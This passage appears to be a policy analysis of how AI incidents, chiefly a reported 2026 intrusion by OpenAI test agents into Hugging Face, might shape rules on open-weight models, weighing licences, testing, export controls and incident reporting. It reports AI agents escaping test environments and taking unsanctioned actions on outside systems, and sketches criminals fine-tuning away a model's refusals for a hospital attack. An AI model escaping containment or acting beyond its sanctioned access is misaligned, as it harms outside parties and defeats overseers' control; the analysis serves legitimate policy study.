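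The government bodies that could check are in a weak position to do so. The natural choice is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but it still had no permanent head in August. One researcher, Collin Burns, held the post for four days in April, according to a letter from the California congressman Ro Khanna (2026). The Cyber Safety Review Board no longer exists. The Alabama subpoena may reveal more, but state lawyers look for violations of law, and a company facing a lawsuit has reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB avoids that problem because lawyers cannot use its reports in suits for damages.

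A rule aimed only at developers would also miss some of the testing. Rep. Greg Casar wrote in an August letter, posted on his office's website (2026), that agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Irregular, a company that evaluates OpenAI's models, identified a separate incident. Governments and contractors run the same kind of test as developers, sometimes on the same models, and would need the same standards.

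### Open weights after the intrusion

The intrusion did not change US rules on open-weight models. In December the official position was still roughly what it had been in 2025, that developers decide for themselves whether to publish. If anything, it was slightly more secure, because the August framework reportedly disclaims any restriction on released models. This position did not reflect enthusiasm for open-weight models. A national security technology strategy published in December lists twelve branches of AI in which the United States intends to lead, and Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight models are not among them. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, however, and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI. The EU's exemptions for open models did not change either.

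The tightening came from China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October its government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) says models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain leading abilities, could face restrictions. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

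According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not using one through its developer's online interface. If the final version keeps that distinction, foreign customers could still buy access to the best Chinese models but might not be able to download them. That would be a real loss for a company that needs a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July.

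Beijing said it wanted to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The intrusion may have strengthened the argument for human control, but it did not start the process. According to a Reuters report cited by the think tank CNAS (2026), China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) in early July, before the intrusion was announced, to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as forbidding public release. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a system taking shape in which companies could freely publish basic models, stronger ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

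CNAS was right to title its October analysis of the draft as a question, "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", because the controls were not yet final and there is little evidence that developers had begun to withhold newer weights voluntarily. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used, that same month. According to the same article, the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. That could affect any strong coding model, because these skills are hard to separate from general coding ability.

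### Proposals for the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Members who could only write letters in August, such as Ramirez and Casar, will belong to the majority, so the hearings they asked for are much more likely. Any new law will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain warning traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A pause would apply to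 both open and closed models, including those inside a company, which the White House framework largely does not cover. It would also stop much work that had no part in the intrusion, and the bill's sponsors are mainly concerned with a larger danger than the one OpenAI's agents posed.

Moran has a separate bill from June that would create a federal system for reporting AI incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Other lawmakers want mandatory testing before release. Open-weight models are still part of the debate, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

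Two modest changes would make the Kill Switch Act fit the July intrusion much better, without any rule on model weights. Its sponsors could keep the exemption for tests that stay contained, but require a report whenever a model under test reaches a system its operators did not mean it to reach. They could also apply the reporting duty to every model a large developer runs, released or not.

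## How other kinds of AI incident would be likely to affect open-weight rules

The intrusion into Hugging Face changed little in American rules on open-weight models, but its causes lay inside a closed lab. The rules would probably change more if criminals did visible harm with an open-weight model. But most of the restrictions available to politicians would do little against such an attack, because the attackers would already have the model's files and its developer would probably be Chinese.

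### Four kinds of incident

There have been too few serious AI incidents to forecast the next policy response precisely. The confidence levels in this table are judgements based on the closest earlier cases.

| Incident | Simplest causal story | Likely change to open-weight rules | Confidence | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control at a closed laboratory | A careless company let its AI escape | None directly, but new testing laws might cover open models | Fairly high | Hugging Face, 2026 |
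| Misuse of a hosted closed model | Criminals or spies tricked the safeguards | None | High, unless people die | Espionage using Claude, 2025 |
| Serious harm with a modified open-weight model | A company handed out a weapon and can't take it back | Limits on Chinese models in government and on American clouds | Moderate | Colgan for the pressure, West for the resistance |
| Attack whose model nobody identifies | Each side supplies its own | None that lasts | Low | JadePuffer, 2026 |

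If another model escaped from a closed laboratory, state attorneys general and safety campaigners would push existing proposals for shutdown powers, compulsory reports and testing before release. California sued OpenAI in November over its models' hacking, and Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds, citing CNBC, that the company has admitted to 80 cases of losing control of its models. The laboratories would mostly resist rules on their internal work.

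A testing law passed after such an event could still cover open models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the reasons for supervising closed models apply equally to open ones. He reports that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. He also points out that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed predecessor, version 1.1, altered an outside company's systems during a test. Congress would find it hard to explain why a testing law should cover version 1.1 but not 1.2.

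If someone misused a hosted closed model, the obvious proposals would be identity checks on customers and faster reporting to the government. Security officials would support both, and AI companies would object to the cost. The 2025 espionage campaign led to one hearing. The government can act much faster against a closed model when it wants to, as it did with Fable 5 in June, because it only has to send one company a letter. Even then its legal footing was uncertain. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply. Stricter checks on closed services would probably also push some criminals towards open models, making an open-model incident more likely.

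A serious attack with a modified open-weight model would strengthen the case for proposals that officials have already considered, such as blacklisting Chinese developers and making American hosts liable. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that seven senators have asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from American phone networks. Closed laboratories would gain commercially from a restriction, whatever they said in public. Nvidia, Microsoft and thousands of small companies would oppose one. Nearly half of the founders in a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, JP Schnapper-Casteras notes in an article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

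The Chinese developers would be as unpopular as the regional airlines were after the Colgan crash, but American businesses rely on them and would be as well organised as the fertiliser industry was after the West explosion. Limits on government purchases and on large cloud companies therefore look more likely than a rule requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing.

The policy response is hardest to predict when nobody identifies the model used in an attack. Closed developers could search their own records, and if none of them found the attack, suspicion would fall on open models. That inference is weak because a company's search can miss things, as Anthropic's did when it searched its evaluations. Opponents of any rule would have a good reason to wait, much as the arson finding at West gave the fertiliser industry an argument. Officials might act on suspicion anyway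 if the damage was large and the attackers appeared to be Chinese.

### A hospital network as an example

Suppose criminals download a strong Chinese open-weight model and train it a little more so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They run it as an agent on rented servers. It logs in to an American hospital group through an old remote-access account, spreads through computers that lack recent security updates and locks the patient records of twelve hospitals. Ambulances have to go elsewhere and several patients die. Police later seize one of the servers and find the model on it, so nobody disputes which model the criminals used.

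The attack is invented, but each part of it has a precedent. Hackers got into Colonial Pipeline through a forgotten account. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released the update that would have stopped it. A good investigation of the hospital attack would probably find these contributing factors:

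- The developer published a model that was good at hacking.
- The criminals could strip out its safeguards cheaply.
- They could rent enough computing power to run it without anyone asking why.
- The remote-access account had no second login step.
- The hospitals installed security updates late.
- Office computers and clinical systems shared one network.
- Nobody noticed the intrusion during the night.
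- Staff had not practised working without computers, and the backups were slow to restore.
- The same group had attacked other organisations, which had not reported it.

Only the first three of the nine factors concern the model. The public argument would mostly be about those three, because the developer would be foreign and easy to blame, while hospitals are respected and short of money.

### A ban on use by American businesses

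The Commerce Department can already block dealings in technology from foreign adversaries through its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. Following either precedent, it could forbid American companies to host Chinese AI models or to send requests to Chinese services.

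Such a ban would not have protected the hospitals, because it would have restrained only law-abiding American businesses, and the criminals had a copy that no order could recall. It would also stop hospitals from using these models to investigate an intrusion. The ban would be hard to draft. Schnapper-Casteras asks how it would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or one that a company ran on its own servers.

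A ban on use addresses a different danger, that the models themselves might be unsafe for the businesses that adopt them. The security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. Waiting also has a cost. Sharma reports that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural phone networks, and that approved costs later reached $4.98 billion with the work still unfinished. These are decent reasons to keep such models out of sensitive systems, and a hospital attack would not strengthen them.

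Sharma also notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The annual defence bill, for example, orders DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Purchasing rules are the easiest kind to pass and the least likely to be struck down in court, so they would probably come first after an attack.

### A licence to publish weights

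A licensing law would require developers to apply to an agency before putting a capable model online. The agency could refuse, attach conditions or ask for changes. American developers would have to comply, but Chinese developers publishing from China would not, and the model in the hospital case was Chinese.

The United States has never required such a licence. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down open development in America would move the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China.

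Beijing could restrict the release of Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't do. The draft export list that China published in October would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). China's leaders have not decided how far to go. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for more open source and, in the same speech, for AI to remain secure and controllable. A deadly attack on American hospitals with a Chinese model might push them toward tighter restrictions, since the same model could be used against Chinese hospitals.

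MacCarthy thinks the objection about enforcement goes too far. He argues that people raised the same objection to gun bans and copyright law, and that anyone who wants a banned model would still have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, both of which American law can reach. He is probably right about casual users, but a gang able to attack a hospital group could find a copy on a file-sharing network and run it on a server abroad. MacCarthy concedes that facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty.

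### Whether weights are speech

A licence to publish would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning rules that make people get permission before they publish.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. Export rules required him to ask the State Department first, and it refused. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, as Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recounts. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case produced no binding ruling, even on source code.

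Weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers can read and learn from, because nobody can read billions of numbers and say what they express. The Lawfare article argues that distributing weights is not generally protected. An opposing Lawfare article argues that rules on language models call for strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available. According to *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026), much depends on whether a court sees weights as functional, like a machine part, or as expressive.

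A court could also avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the law justified anyway. But Congress had written that law and named a foreign adversary in it. A licence that an agency created for American developers without a clear instruction from Congress would be much harder to defend.

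Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, because nobody knows how a court would rule. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Even if weights turned out not to be speech, these protections would make it harder for officials to refuse a licence to a company they disliked.

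### Testing before release, with tiers

Testing would tie the restriction to what a model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers in which a developer may publish more openly the better it can show that a release is safe. A regulator might let developers publish weak models freely, but require them to release stronger ones first to vetted researchers and security teams and to offer the strongest only through a hosted service.

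Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by training them further or by training a new model on their outputs. This is not a strong answer, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account. A better answer is to strip the safeguards before testing and measure what the model can do without them. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, which is another reason to judge an open model by its abilities.

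Testing can be quick, but politics can delay the results. The American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, though neither government had any power to stop the release. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that American testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

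Foreign developers would take part only if they had something to lose. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes access to the American market as the incentive, which every model would earn by passing safety tests. Moonshot might care about that access, because its licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3 commercially. Sharma reports that Moonshot's income from its own paid service has tripled since the release. But a developer with state support and customers elsewhere could publish anyway, and the hospital attackers would have needed only one such developer.

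### Duties on platforms and clouds

American law comes closest to reaching the attackers through hosting platforms and cloud companies. A law could require platforms to remove models that fail official tests and cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing power. Truth on the Market also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse, although it opposes export controls.

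This is more practical for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too big for an ordinary computer, so a gang would have to rent or own specialised servers. In the hospital case, a cloud company that checked its customers might have noticed the criminals or at least recorded who they were. But the criminals could have rented servers in a country without such checks or used a smaller model, and small models keep improving.

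Platforms would also have to look for tampering. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to War on the Rocks. Checking for such files would protect people who download models, but it wouldn't address criminal use of models that work as intended.

Large providers currently do little of this testing. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. Its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly.

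### Export controls

Export controls could apply to weights or to chips. Another Just Security article argues that controlling the weights of American open models would force developers to check everyone who downloads them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The controls can't apply to weights that a Chinese company exports from China. Blacklisting the company doesn't keep its models from spreading either. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and Hugging Face still used one of its models in July.

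Chips are a better target for controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that chip controls can work if they apply at the right chokepoints. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close one gap, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need extra licences.

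This might slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does not affect those already released. Controls on access to American models can also send customers elsewhere. Lawfare gives the example of a Chinese laboratory that released an open model the day after the June order against Anthropic.

### Measures that work whatever the model

The six factors inside and around the hospitals need more routine remedies, including faster updates, a second login step, separate networks and practice working on paper. None of these depends on who made the model or whether its weights are public. Strong models could also help, if hospitals and the companies that protect them had approved access before an emergency. Incident reports from the gang's earlier victims might have shown the hospitals which kind of account to close. The table compares the measures, assuming each was already in force when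 the attack began.

| Measure | Capable model in criminals' hands | Computing power to run it | Weak logins and late updates | Slow detection and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US businesses | No | No | No | No |
| US licence to publish weights | Not for a Chinese model | No | No | No |
| Testing with tiers | Only if the developer takes part | No | No | No |
| Duties on platforms and clouds | Partly | Partly | No | No |
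| Chip export controls | Later models only | No | No | No |
| Faster updates and safer logins | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strong models for defenders | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Duties on platforms and clouds would be the only restrictions on models that are reliably on-target in this case, and even they would be easy to evade. Licensing and chip controls would be hazard-level measures. The ban on use would be off-target, unless one defines the danger as Chinese technology in general.

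Defenders of restrictions can reasonably reply that hospitals have struggled with basic security for decades, and that a model that gives thousands of unskilled criminals expert help could overwhelm even the hospitals that improve. If so, delaying the strongest open models would be worthwhile, provided that hospitals used the preparation time AISI describes to fix their security.

The balance is different for biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of a quick software update. According to MacCarthy, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it answered, though that doesn't establish that the answer would have worked. Open models also aren't the only source of such knowledge. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that four leading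 American developers disclosed in 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology.

A would-be attacker still has to turn instructions into physical material, often by ordering synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, whichever model the customer used. Screening fails when a supplier doesn't take part or when the attacker has a machine that makes DNA. It addresses only this route and would not have helped the hospitals.

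### Preparing before the event

An independent investigator for AI incidents would be the most useful of three preparations that could make the response to the next incident better fit its causes. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both punishing past failures and learning from them, because people who fear a fine don't report. The FAA addressed this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the program through which pilots report their mistakes. Companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because it can't punish them and partly because they get access to what it learns.

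An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB would need authority from Congress, so that a new administration couldn't dismiss its members by memo. It would also need the right to see a company's records without an invitation, a right that METR and Redwood Research lacked in July. Companies would want its findings kept out of lawsuits. That would be a sacrifice for victims, and state attorneys general who are already suing would object. The investigator would also have to delay publishing some findings, since Wei and Heim warn that publishing security weaknesses can help attackers.

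Governments could also agree in advance on when an incident is serious enough to tell other governments about. Arcadia Impact's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* sets out eight criteria. Officials first check that AI was a cause and that the case is in scope. Some events then trigger escalation at once, even before harm is confirmed. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. Otherwise, officials look for a pattern of related events and weigh the severity, the chance of spread across borders and any irreversible effects. Near misses can justify an alert if other developers share the weakness.

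The July intrusion would have met the loss-of-control trigger as soon as OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. The hospital attack would probably qualify only because of its severity, since the developer had deliberately published the weights and no longer controlled the model. Developers of open-weight models would not see the warning signs of such an attack, so the first reports have to come from victims, security companies and hosting firms, but most AI reporting rules place the duty on developers.

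The last preparation, drafting proposals before they are needed, is also the most doubtful, because prepared proposals such as the 1,500-hour rule have caused some of the worst mismatches between incidents and the rules that follow them. A group that has spent years writing a ban on Chinese models will find a reason for it in almost any attack, so more preparation by such groups would make the mismatches worse.

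Having no proposals ready doesn't solve this, since people without a draft tend to take someone else's, and writing a rule from scratch can take years, as it did after Bhopal. Drafters could help by covering several kinds of incident and stating in advance which kind each measure is for. An opponent could then point out that a licence for publishing weights was never meant to address an escape from a closed laboratory. Advocates have little reason to limit their proposals this way, so the work probably falls to congressional staff, testing institutes and outside researchers with no product to protect.

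Emergency measures could also expire, as the TSA's pipeline directives do after a year. If Congress limited the first measures after a hospital attack to a year, it would have to reconsider them, and by then investigators might know how the criminals got in.
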